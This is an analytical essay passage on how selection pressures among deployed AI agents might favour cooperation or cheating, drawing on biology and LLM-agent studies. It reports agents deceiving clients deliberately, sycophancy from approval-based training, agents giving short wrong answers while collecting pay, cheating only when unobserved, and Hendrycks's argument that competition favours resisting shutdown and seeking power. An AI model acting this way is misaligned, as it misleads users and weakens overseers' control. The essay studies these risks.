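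### Cancer as cheating inside a body

Almost all the cells in an animal's body descend from one fertilised egg, so they are about as closely related as cells can be. Cheaters arise among them anyway, by mutation. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as a breakdown of five kinds of cooperation on which a body depends:

| Form of cooperation | What healthy cells do | What cancer cells do |
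|---|---|---|
| Limits on growth | Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Die when they are damaged or no longer useful | Survive when they should die |
| Division of labour | Specialise in the work of their tissue | Lose their specialised form |
| Sharing of resources | Take a share of oxygen and nutrients | Attract new blood vessels and take more |
| Upkeep of surroundings | Maintain the material between cells | Break it down, which helps them invade |

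Aktipis and colleagues count at least seven separate origins of complex multicellular life, including animals, land plants and several groups of fungi and algae. They found failures in the division of labour in every form of multicellular life they surveyed. In their definition, a cell cheats if it gains an advantage over other cells by breaking the shared rules, and they don't suggest that it follows an evolved strategy. Similarly, an AI agent can be a defector without intending to cheat. For example, an agent that keeps running after its task is finished might take computing power from others only because its developer forgot to set a limit.

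Cheaters may also cooperate with one another. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis suggests that selection among clusters of cancer cells could favour cells that help their whole cluster by releasing growth factors or signals that prompt new blood vessels to grow. These cells would cooperate within the tumour while cheating the body, much like the two agents that approve each other's code without reading it.

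Most cancers die with the body in which they arise, but a few spread from one animal to another, as in Tasmanian devils and soft-shell clams. Aktipis and colleagues report that the clam cancer affects up to 95% of animals in some populations, mainly in autumn. A defecting AI agent would be more like these cancers than ordinary ones if other companies had copied it before its own team failed.

### Genes that cheat the rest of the genome

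The genes in one body mostly depend on that body's success in reproducing. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission without helping the organism, and often while harming it. In animals that reproduce sexually, an ordinary gene present in one copy has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. But male house mice with one copy of a selfish genetic element called the t haplotype can pass it to 90% or more of their young, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies often die before birth or, if they are male, are sterile.

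A short calculation shows how much harm such an element can do and still spread. Suppose that carriers of either sex pass it to a fraction *d* of their offspring but have fewer offspring than other animals by a fraction *s*. When the element is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy, and the element increases if

2*d*(1 − *s*) > 1

An ordinary gene has *d* = 1/2, so it can't increase if it does any harm. With *d* = 0.9, the element spreads even if it reduces carriers' offspring by up to 44%. This is multilevel selection again, with genes competing inside each animal and animals competing with one another.

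Other selfish elements, called transposable elements, make extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. These sequences and their remains make up nearly half of human DNA, though most can no longer move. Transposable elements occasionally cross between species. The P element entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species and, during the twentieth century, spread through wild populations worldwide within a few decades.

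The comparison with AI agents works best for skill files and memory, which can spread without the rest of the agent. Text that makes any agent reading it pass it on, like the malicious instructions Hammond and colleagues describe, could become common even if it made those agents less useful. Someone who counted only successful agents could miss this, because the text could spread among them faster than its harmful effects removed the agents carrying it.

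### Measuring the same things in AI agents

In October 2026 Aktipis appeared on the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast. The episode, *Can Evolution Teach AI?* (2026), ranged from cells to societies and included what people can learn from models of cooperation about building and living with AI. The biological results suggest several quantities that researchers would need to measure before applying such models to real populations of agents.

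The most basic measurement is how much a cheater gains over a cooperator in the same group. A researcher could put two versions of an agent in one team, identical except that one contributes and the other doesn't, and count how many copies principals make of each. The result would be less stable than in yeast, because an agent may foresee when someone will check its work and cheat only when nobody will. A test that the agent recognises could therefore understate how much it cheats.

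That gain usually changes as cheaters become more common. *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* (Hoang, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) describes a mutant that lacks a signal needed to build fruiting bodies. The mutant can't build them on its own. When mixed with normal cells, it makes more than its share of spores, but only if the mixture starts with enough normal cells.

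How well cheaters do can depend on the total number of individuals as well as the share that cheat. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes yeast cells that form clusters, which sink faster than single cells, and cheaters that attach to the clusters and sink with them. The cheaters do well in dense populations but rarely meet a cluster in sparse ones. To test for a similar effect in AI agents, a researcher would have to vary the defectors' share and the total number of agents separately. Agents can also change their behaviour during a task when they notice what others are doing, while a yeast strain's share changes only as fast as its cells divide and die.

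Cooperators do better when more of the benefit stays close to them, as the yeast model illustrates. Among agents, the quantity to measure is the fraction of a contribution's benefit that returns to the contributor or its copies. For sugar, this fraction depends largely on how far the molecules drift, while for a shared file it depends on read permissions, which an administrator can quickly change.

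The supply of new cheaters also matters, though perhaps less than expected. By the age of 60, an estimated 100 billion cells in a person's body carry mutations associated with cancer, according to the Champalimaud Foundation's *What Really Causes Cancer?* (2026). Blue whales have about ten million times as many cells as mice, yet they don't get more cancer, a puzzle called Peto's paradox. Large animals have evolved stronger defences, which probably explains part of it. The cancer biologist James DeGregori stresses the condition of the tissue, since the same mutation can make a cell less competitive in young tissue and more competitive in ageing tissue.

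For AI agents, the corresponding rate is how often copying or rewriting a cooperator produces a defector. It would be hard to estimate from past copies, because people edit agents on purpose and a single model update can change millions of them at once. Such an update could introduce or remove defection in all of them, whereas mutations generally arise in one cell at a time.

The last quantity is the time between group renewals. Chuang and colleagues had to pool their cultures while these were still growing. If they had waited longer, mixtures with 20% and 80% producers would have reached similar sizes, and groups with more producers would have lost their advantage. A company would need to record how many rounds of copying take place inside its teams before it compares the teams and forms new ones, and whether the more cooperative teams are still ahead by then.

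Frequent renewal may protect agents less well than it protects bacteria. In these experiments cheating passed from parent to offspring, so unless a new mutation arose, a well without cheaters stayed free of them until the next mixing. Agents in different teams may read the same skill library or message board and copy what they find, so a new way of cheating could reach every team before the company next compares them.

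## Which traits competition for deployment favours

Nobody knows which traits cause an AI agent to be copied more in the market. Researchers therefore cannot yet study them as microbiologists study cheating, by choosing a trait in advance and building one strain that has it and one that lacks it. Some have tried to deduce the traits from the theory of natural selection, and they expect competition to favour agents that deceive people and resist shutdown. Others have let agents or models compete, and have mostly seen corner-cutting and exaggeration.

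### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, whatever their developers wanted.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will dominate because of competition. In his account, companies and armed forces adopt the agents that work best, because those that hold back lose to their rivals. They give the agents larger and vaguer tasks, and stop checking the work to save money after months without a mistake. Eventually agents help to design the next agents, and people gradually lose influence over the result. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, since less careful developers' agents will outcompete its own. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented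 global coordination could prevent it.

Two chess programs have been compared as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its way of choosing moves was much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency to get better performance. The example supports the claim that competition can erode a safety property, but it isn't evidence about selfishness, since AlphaZero just plays board games.

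Hendrycks's main argument that competition favours selfishness is that it erodes constraints on agents' behaviour. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when doing so is profitable, so it should do at least as well.

This argument assumes that principals can't tell the two agents apart or don't mind the difference. A bank that has to pay its agents' fines might choose the law-abiding agent even if it costs more. The argument is stronger where the harm falls on outsiders or where nobody can trace it.

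Hendrycks lists four traits that might spread among many separately developed agents: being useful, merely appearing useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. Appearing useful could spread because people reward answers they believe are right. When an AI system knows more than its user, the user may give a higher reward to a false answer that matches their beliefs than to a true one.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that people still control which AI systems reproduce. An essay on the website Human Progress argues that consumers want friendly and accurate AI, so current selection pressures mostly favour the opposite of selfishness.

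*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that these pressures would not give AI a desire to dominate, but argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. It warns that chatbots may then confirm people's unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs, and cites cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, as part of appearing useful, so the two sides disagree more about domination than about sycophancy.

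### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases an individual's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions that kill a rival's cubs are selfish in this sense, because the mother is then readier to mate with them. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense too.

Whether selection "often" favours selfish behaviour depends on what counts as selfish. If any behaviour that gets an agent copied more is selfish, then selection favours selfishness by definition, and an honest agent that everybody installs is as selfish as a fraudulent one. If selfish behaviour must also harm others, the premise is a substantive claim, but it isn't true in general. In the example of two unequal teams, selection favoured the agents that helped their teammates to their own disadvantage. Hendrycks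 accepts that cooperation evolves in some circumstances, as in ants, but argues that AI development isn't one of them.

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao object to emphasizing selfishness at all, as is clear from the title of their 2026 paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". They still take the danger seriously, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite them among those who warn that AI systems could begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

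Danger is worth separating from selfishness because a harmful trait can spread even when the harm does not benefit its carrier. Suppose that an agent answers faster because it keeps every customer's private details in its notes. Customers choose it for its speed, and the practice spreads. When the details leak, customers suffer, but the leak does not lead to more copies of the agent. Someone who searched only for agents that benefit from doing harm would miss this one.

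### Paying for accuracy and charging for tokens

In simulated markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues, a harmful trait emerged that nobody had rewarded. The agents all ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a typical task was to subtract one product of five-digit numbers from another. The researchers switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them out in its answer.

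Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 units for a wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other market had no fine for errors but charged 1 unit per token, so an agent made money only if it used fewer than 100 tokens. At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so an average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in its fifth round.

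The researchers ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of the control with random replacement. The averages were:

| | Fines for errors | Charge per token | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
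| Share of final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Each market produced agents with the traits it rewarded. In the market that charged for tokens, agents were also wrong nine times out of ten, although accuracy was neither rewarded nor penalised there. The instructions that spread in that market included "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", while instructions to double-check calculations spread in the market that fined errors.

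Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, so rewriting alone, without selection, might account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. That market still finished well above the control, by a margin that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. Its increase in token use was too close to the control's to attribute to selection. The evidence that selection caused the collapse in accuracy is stronger, because accuracy there ended 57 points below the control even though rewriting alone tended to raise it.

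The lineages suggest that selection was also harsher in the market that charged for tokens. In the market with fines, an average agent ended up earning about 70 units a round, so it was in little danger of bankruptcy. With a charge per token, even the evolved agents lost about 60 units a round on average, so replacement probably continued until the end. That would help to explain why so few lineages survived.

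By the definition used here, these short-answer agents are defectors, because they collect full pay and leave whoever needed the sum with a wrong number. Pilgrim and colleagues note that they resemble Hendrycks's selfish agents, but stress that no agent was pursuing its own interest. Hendrycks never required such a motive, so the result fits his prediction about behaviour. But the agents gained nothing from being wrong, and one that could have got the sums right in 50 tokens would have done just as well.

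A customer who checked the sums would stop using such agents immediately. The experiment applies better to work that nobody checks or can check. The pressure on token use is realistic, since operators of most AI systems pay for tokens or limit them.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy was a correlated trait, so it fell when selection acted on another trait tied to it. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard treatment of such traits in 1983, and it follows from the Price equation.

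Let *a* be an agent's accuracy, *t* its token use and *w* the number of copies it leaves, divided by the population's average. Suppose that each extra percentage point of accuracy changes *w* by an amount β*a*, and each extra token changes it by β*t*, with the other trait held fixed. If copying is exact, the change in average accuracy is

Δ*a* = β*a* × Var(*a*) + β*t* × Cov(*a*, *t*)

Here Var(*a*), the variance of accuracy, measures how much agents differ in accuracy. The term containing it is the change in accuracy caused by selection on accuracy itself. The other term is the change in accuracy caused by selection on token use, which can be large even if β*a* is zero. For any number of traits, biologists write the relation as Δ*z* = **G**β, where β lists the strength of selection on each trait and **G** is the matrix of the traits' heritable variances and covariances.

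Four invented agents are enough to see how it works:

| Agent | Tokens | Accuracy | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 2 |
| B | 300 | 30% | 1 |
| C | 300 | 50% | 1 |
| D | 500 | 70% | 0 |

Only token use affects how many copies an agent leaves. B and C differ in accuracy but use the same number of tokens, so they leave one copy each. The next generation is two copies of A and one each of B and C. Average token use falls from 300 to 200, and average accuracy falls from 40% to 25%. The equation gives the same change in accuracy. Each extra token reduces the number of copies by 0.005, and the covariance between token use and accuracy is 3,000, so accuracy changes by −0.005 × 3,000 = −15 percentage points.

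Now suppose the principal starts checking some of the answers. The variance of accuracy among these agents is 500, so accuracy holds steady only if each percentage point earns 0.03 extra copies, because 0.03 × 500 = 15. A smaller reward would slow the decline without stopping it. Rewarding accuracy strongly enough to hold it steady also favours agents that use more tokens, so average token use falls by only 10 instead of 100. When two traits are this closely correlated, a principal can't keep one and get rid of the other until someone produces an agent that has the first without the second.

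In Pilgrim and colleagues' data, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.81 among agents in the market that charged for tokens and 0.78 in the control. Selection therefore didn't create the link, which exists because the model gets more sums right when it writes out the steps. If selection acts only on token use and copying is exact, cutting average token use by one standard deviation lowers average accuracy by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. That is only a rough guide to these markets, because the model rewrote each prompt when copying it and nobody measured how much of each trait the copies inherited.

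Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about this link, but they cite others that came as a surprise. In one case, models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. In another, training for human approval made models sycophantic at the expense of accuracy. A company that selects agents for speed or low cost usually won't have data on which other traits come with them.

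### Models trained to please an audience

Competition for approval might favour deception more directly if false claims win customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models were told to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

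For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played an audience of twenty people, who commented on each message and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

This is training rather than selection on a population, because gradient descent adjusts a single model. Choosing the better of two messages is a kind of selection among messages, but no agent was copied or replaced at another's expense. The results show how an audience's approval can change a model, and a company that used sales figures to choose among rival agents might see a similar effect.

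The trained models generally won more often against their untrained versions. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for problems, and these are the percentages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
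| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates went up. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training.

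It is also unclear how much the false claims contributed to the wins. Training improved Qwen's sales by at most about half a percentage point, yet its misrepresentation rose under both training methods. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown what this kind of training does when nobody's preferences guide it, which was the purpose of Pilgrim and colleagues' control.

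People who compared pairs of product descriptions for El and Zou preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Customers usually can't tell whether a pitch they like is true, so they can reward a false one without wanting to be misled.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a market where deceiving the customer was even easier. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based only on their public statements. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the profiles, counted the false claims.

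After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the neutral condition, where agents had no guidance on whether to be honest, win rates across the six models, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and three Chinese developers, rose from 2–10% before the rewrite to 20–48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 84–94% to 90–98%.

The study tested self-revision, despite the word "evolving" in its title. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and none left more copies than another. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. To show that, they would have needed to put a few honest agents in a population of deceivers and find that honesty did not spread.

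The agents were also deceptive before the rewrite, but afterwards they deceived somewhat more often. Averaged over the six models, the share of turns that contained a falsehood rose from 48% to 63%, and false claims per session rose from 3.3 to 3.7. Win rates rose from 6% to 37%, which seems too large an increase for about a tenth more false claims to explain. The agents may have learned to write better bids, or to tell more convincing lies.

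Other results suggest that agents don't win by lying more. Giving agents permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive before any rewriting, but did little to help them win. When Ying and colleagues steered the rewrite towards honesty, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, though about 40% of its turns still contained something false. Strategies developed for deception did carry over better to new situations. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every time with a strategy developed for deception and 67% of the time with one developed for honesty. An agent can reuse an invented qualification anywhere, but has to fit an honest bid to the facts of each contract.

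The agents' reflections suggest that much of the deception was deliberate. Gemini's reflections contained an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns after neutral revision. When Ying and colleagues asked the agents to assess their own conduct, those in the neutral and honesty conditions identified all the deception the auditor found. Agents steered towards deception missed about 30% of it, sometimes describing it as strategic necessity.

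The client in this market never found out whether the winner could do the job. Real clients do, at least sometimes, and they talk to one another. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation. A bidder that promises what it can't deliver might win its first contract but lose later ones, and whether it spreads would depend on how soon clients notice and how many new clients it can reach in the meantime.

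### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened with a deployed model in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Users complained almost at once, and on 27 April the company changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

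Training and selection both contributed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this signal, together with other changes, had probably weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then had to decide whether to release the model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

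If an agent's rating depends on both the quality of its work and how much it pleases the rater, selection will favour both traits. In the Lande–Arnold relation, each has a positive β. Better work and more flattery can then spread together, and it will be unclear from rising ratings alone which is responsible. Scoring agents on something flattery can't affect, such as whether a program passes its tests, removes the advantage of flattery, though an agent might still find a flaw in the tests.

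The reversal supports the view that people still control which AI systems spread. OpenAI began the rollback three days after completing the release, in response to public complaints about a change that users could see in almost every conversation, but a subtler change might have stayed. The rollback was also quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. If it had published the weights, other people could have kept using the flattering version.

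### Self-preservation and power-seeking

The studies so far support the claim that competition favours two of the four traits on Hendrycks's list, usefulness and the appearance of usefulness. Only Pilgrim and colleagues observed selection spreading traits through a population of agents. Accuracy spread where errors were heavily penalised, and short, mostly wrong answers spread where token use was heavily penalised. In the other studies, misrepresentation came from training and self-revision, and sycophancy came from training combined with a release decision. The claims about self-preservation and power-seeking are still supported only by argument, because none of these experiments gave agents a way to avoid replacement or to acquire more resources than the rules allowed.

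The argument that competition favours self-preservation starts with a company that has two agents, one that it can switch off at any time and one that has become part of its daily operations. When the company cuts costs, it will drop the first. Repeated across many companies, this leaves a population of agents that are hard to remove. Hendrycks adds that a capable agent might deliberately make itself hard to remove, for example by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it less reliable. He also argues that competition favours power-seeking, because an agent with more money, access and influence achieves more of what its principal wants, so principals adopt it more widely.

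*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI is not under selection for a wish to dominate, since users prefer a system that pleases them. That is a reasonable reply to the idea of an agent that wants power, but Hendrycks's argument about shutdown doesn't require the agent to want anything. A submissive agent can be very hard to switch off if people have grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had done nothing to save itself, but its manner had made people want to keep it, and that is enough to affect how long a model survives.

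One case of people missing a model does not establish a trend. Competition can also favour agents that are easy to replace, because companies know the drawbacks of depending on a supplier and some will pay extra to avoid them. Whether hard-to-remove agents spread depends on whether buyers can recognise them beforehand. They probably can when the obstacle is a contract or a file format, but less easily when it is a habit staff develop over a year of use.

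Both traits might also arise without selection, through what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a capable agent might seek both. If an agent resisted shutdown in a test, that would therefore be evidence of a dangerous trait, but it wouldn't show that competition had favoured the trait.

To show that competition for deployment selects for self-preservation, a researcher would have to compare the number of copies of agents with and without that trait. The experiment could build on Pilgrim and colleagues' design. Some prompts could tell agents to keep their working notes in a form that only they can read, so that a replacement would have to start from nothing. Simulated customers would then decide each round whether to switch agents. If those prompts became more common than in a control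 with random replacement, even though the agents' answers were no better, that would be the first direct evidence of such selection.

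## What selection does to agents that share a resource

Agents that share a computing budget or a calendar can gain at each other's expense, unlike the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, which never met. Several research groups have put such agents into simple games, copied those that earned more and recorded which kinds took over. Defectors took over in large anonymous groups but usually failed to displace cooperators when the same two agents met many times.

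### Games with a copying rule

In these experiments, a game determines what each agent can do and what it earns. An agent's total payoff over a set number of games is its fitness. A copying rule uses these payoffs to determine which agents are copied, and a mutation rule occasionally switches an agent to another type at random, so a type that has died out can return.

Some experimenters delete the poorest agents and replace them. Others use imitation, in which every agent stays but may change its behaviour. Each agent looks at one other, chosen at random, and copies it with probability

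1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

The payoff difference is the other agent's payoff minus that of the agent deciding whether to copy it, and β sets how much payoffs matter. If β is 1, the chance of copying is 73% when the other agent earns 1 unit more, 50% when the two earn the same, and 27% when the other earns 1 unit less, so agents quite often copy an agent that earns less. If β is 4, the chance is 98% when the other agent earns 1 unit more and 2% when it earns 1 unit less. When payoff differences are small, the rule changes a large population in nearly the same way as the replicator equation.

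### 512 users choose a model and an attitude

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each game and attitude, each model wrote 512 strategies in ordinary language, prompted by words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", and then turned them into short programs. The programs, rather than the models, played the games, which made large groups practical to simulate. A developer could also read such a program before deploying it.

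The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, each player keeps or contributes 1 unit, and the group shares twice the total contributed. In the collective risk game, players make the same choice, but everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players take either a small helping or one twice as large from a stock that regrows. The stock never shrinks if everyone takes the small helping, but a single round in which everyone takes the larger one destroys it permanently. Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

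In each generation the users played four games in random groups of 4 or of 64, then imitated one another with β = 1. Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so even the best possible rival had only a 73% chance of being copied by the worst-off user. An imitator took over the other user's model and attitude but drew a new strategy from that set, since users rarely know exactly what an assistant does. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which comes to two or three changes per generation in the whole population. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs:

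| Game | Group size | Most common combination | Users with Collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Selfish Gemini (27%) | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | Selfish GPT (65%) | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Selfish GPT (38%) | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Selfish GPT (80%) | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Collective Gemini (43%) | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | Selfish Claude (38%) | 19% | 15% |

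Welfare is the group's total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In the collective risk game, the worst possible result is to fall one contribution short, which wastes everything the group gave. A group of 64 in which nobody gives anything scores 24%, slightly above the 23% in that game. The large groups almost never averted the disaster.

Small groups did much better, but only partly because of selection. Without selection, random changes would keep about half of the users Collective, and only the common pool game in groups of four ended above that. In the public goods game with groups of four, the Collective share fell from 53% at β = 0.25 to 40% at β = 1 and 18% at β = 4. Part of the cooperation in the table therefore survived because selection was weak.

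An agent's instructions are also a poor guide to what it does. At β = 4, 87% of users in the small common pool groups ended up with Selfish Gemini, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's Selfish strategies evidently take little enough in small groups for the stock to last, so their effect is mostly cooperative even though they would count as defectors by their prompt.

### Group size and private return

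Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier in the public goods game at two for both group sizes. A contributor gets back 1/2 of its contribution in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64, so members of the larger groups also had a much weaker private incentive to contribute. To separate the effect of group size from the effect of this lower return, one could use a multiplier of 32 in groups of 64, which would restore the return to 1/2.

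The private return probably isn't the main reason for the difference, though. If every agent either always contributed or never did, defectors would be ahead on the 0-to-1 payoff scale by 0.25 on average in groups of 4 and by 0.33 in groups of 64. With this copying rule and mutation rate, contributors would fall to about 2% of the population in both cases, whereas the actual Collective share in groups of 4 was 40%.

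The calculation leaves out how the strategies respond to one another. A typical Collective strategy from Claude always contributes if at least half of the others did so in the previous round, and becomes less likely to contribute as that number falls. In a group of 4, a defector is one of the three others that each agent sees, so it may soon lose their contributions. In a group of 64, it is one of 63, and hardly any agents react. When Willis and colleagues mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model, welfare in Claude's and GPT's public goods groups collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%.

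Their explanation is group selection. Small groups are more often all Collective by chance, and all-Collective groups do very well. But in a dilemma like this one, random grouping can't favour agents that always contribute, as the random teams of ten showed. It could help here only because Collective agents limit their losses by ceasing to contribute when they are among defectors.

### How long a takeover would take

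Willis and colleagues describe their results as the states towards which imitation pushes a population, and they make no claim about how soon a real one would get there. Under the copying rule, the time depends heavily on how far ahead Selfish users are. In a large population that starts half Collective and half Selfish, with β = 1 and no mutation, the Collective share falls to 10% in about 44 generations if Selfish users are ahead by 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and in about 440 if they are ahead by 0.01.

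A generation is the time in which each user compares assistants with one other user and decides whether to switch. Forty-four generations would take ten months if users did this weekly, or 44 years if they did it yearly. Nobody has measured this interval or β for real users. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and the effort or expense of switching, both of which would slow the change in the population. Developers might well replace all three models before the population settled, which would introduce a new set of strategies and possibly lead to a different end state.

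### Pairs that can retaliate

Earlier work had found more cooperation, at least with some models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used twelve agents that all ran the same model. In each round, the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see how generous the recipient had recently been to someone else, so giving could earn a good reputation. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

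Over ten generations, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer on average. Those running GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs, and those running Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes improved and then crashed. Claude failed in two of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources in those runs, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful ones. This small initial difference suggests a tipping point, though five runs are too few to locate it.

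It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that such a bias in how new agents rewrite strategies could explain the trends. Pilgrim and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for including a control without selection. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

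Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. A population of twelve started with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent. This process repeated until only one attitude remained.

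The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each tested with three styles of prompt. The cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They did badly because their partners retaliated. With the standard prompt, GPT's aggressive strategies earned 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, barely more than the payoff for mutual defection, while two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 each.

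Retaliation works less well when errors change agents' moves. When Zúñiga Bolívar randomly reversed one move in ten, aggressive agents took over more often in all twelve combinations. When they also started with eight of the twelve places, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

The count of ten out of twelve is a weak measure, because cooperative and neutral strategies mostly cooperate with each other and earn almost the same. In *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, one fixed model turned every model's strategies into programs so that differences in coding skill couldn't affect the result. When a second model redid a tenth of the programs, the most frequent winner changed in five of twelve combinations, always between cooperative and neutral. The rate of aggressive takeover was more stable. With the standard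 prompt, it was 1% for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Those four rates average 5%, the same as the four Western models' rates, so rates differ much more between individual models than between the two groups of countries. Zúñiga Bolívar found that among the Western models, the outcome correlated most strongly with the developer. This finding calls for caution because Google's two models had rates of 2% and 14%.

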